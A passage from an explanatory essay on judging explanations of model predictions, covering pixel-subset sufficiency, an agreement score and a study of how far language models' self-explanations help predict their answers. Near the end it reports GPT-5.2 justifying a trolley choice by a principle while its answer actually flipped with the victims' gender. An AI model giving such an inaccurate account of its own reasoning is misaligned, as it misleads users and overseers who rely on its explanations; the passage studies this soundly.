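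The selected pixels are sufficient for the prediction when the rest of the image is blank, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them when it sees the full photograph. Filling the other pixels from random photographs would help to test whether it does. If the 51 pixels kept the prediction the same across many fillings, the blank background couldn't be the explanation, although the mixed images would still be unusual. The pizza example is more convincing than the scattered pixels, because plates and tables tend to appear in photographs of pizza and a network could well have learned to use them.

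### Explanations that help people predict the model

Some researchers judge explanations by how well they help predict the model's answers, rather than by whether they match its internal steps. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar inputs.

The agreement score fits this view. An observer who learns that S is sufficient can predict the same class for any other input with the same values on S. If these inputs come from the replacement distribution, the agreement score is the share of those predictions that are correct. Conditional draws are the natural choice here, because the score then measures how well the observer would do on realistic inputs. On this view, the copied feature deserves its perfect score, since it predicts the output perfectly even though the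 model ignores it. Programs A and B also have equally good explanations, because an observer would make the same correct predictions about both.

Mayne and colleagues test explanations that language models write of their own answers. A model might, for example, decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in at most two features, and predicts the first model's answer with and without the explanation. If a₁ is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and a₀ is its accuracy without, the normalised simulatability gain is

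NSG = (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

This has the same form as the correction for the empty set, with a₀ as the floor. For example, an increase from 0.70 to 0.79 gives a gain of 0.3, so the explanation removes 30% of the errors.

For 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The comparison questions can change features that the explanation names, so this test covers cases that the agreement score leaves out. But the gain doesn't show that the explanations describe the model's internal process. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves, but explanations from a model with no access to the first one's internal process still provided most of the benefit.

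Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. An agreement test could catch this mistake by resampling gender, which the explanation doesn't mention, while keeping the equal numbers and the need to act fixed. The model's answer would change, which would lower the score.
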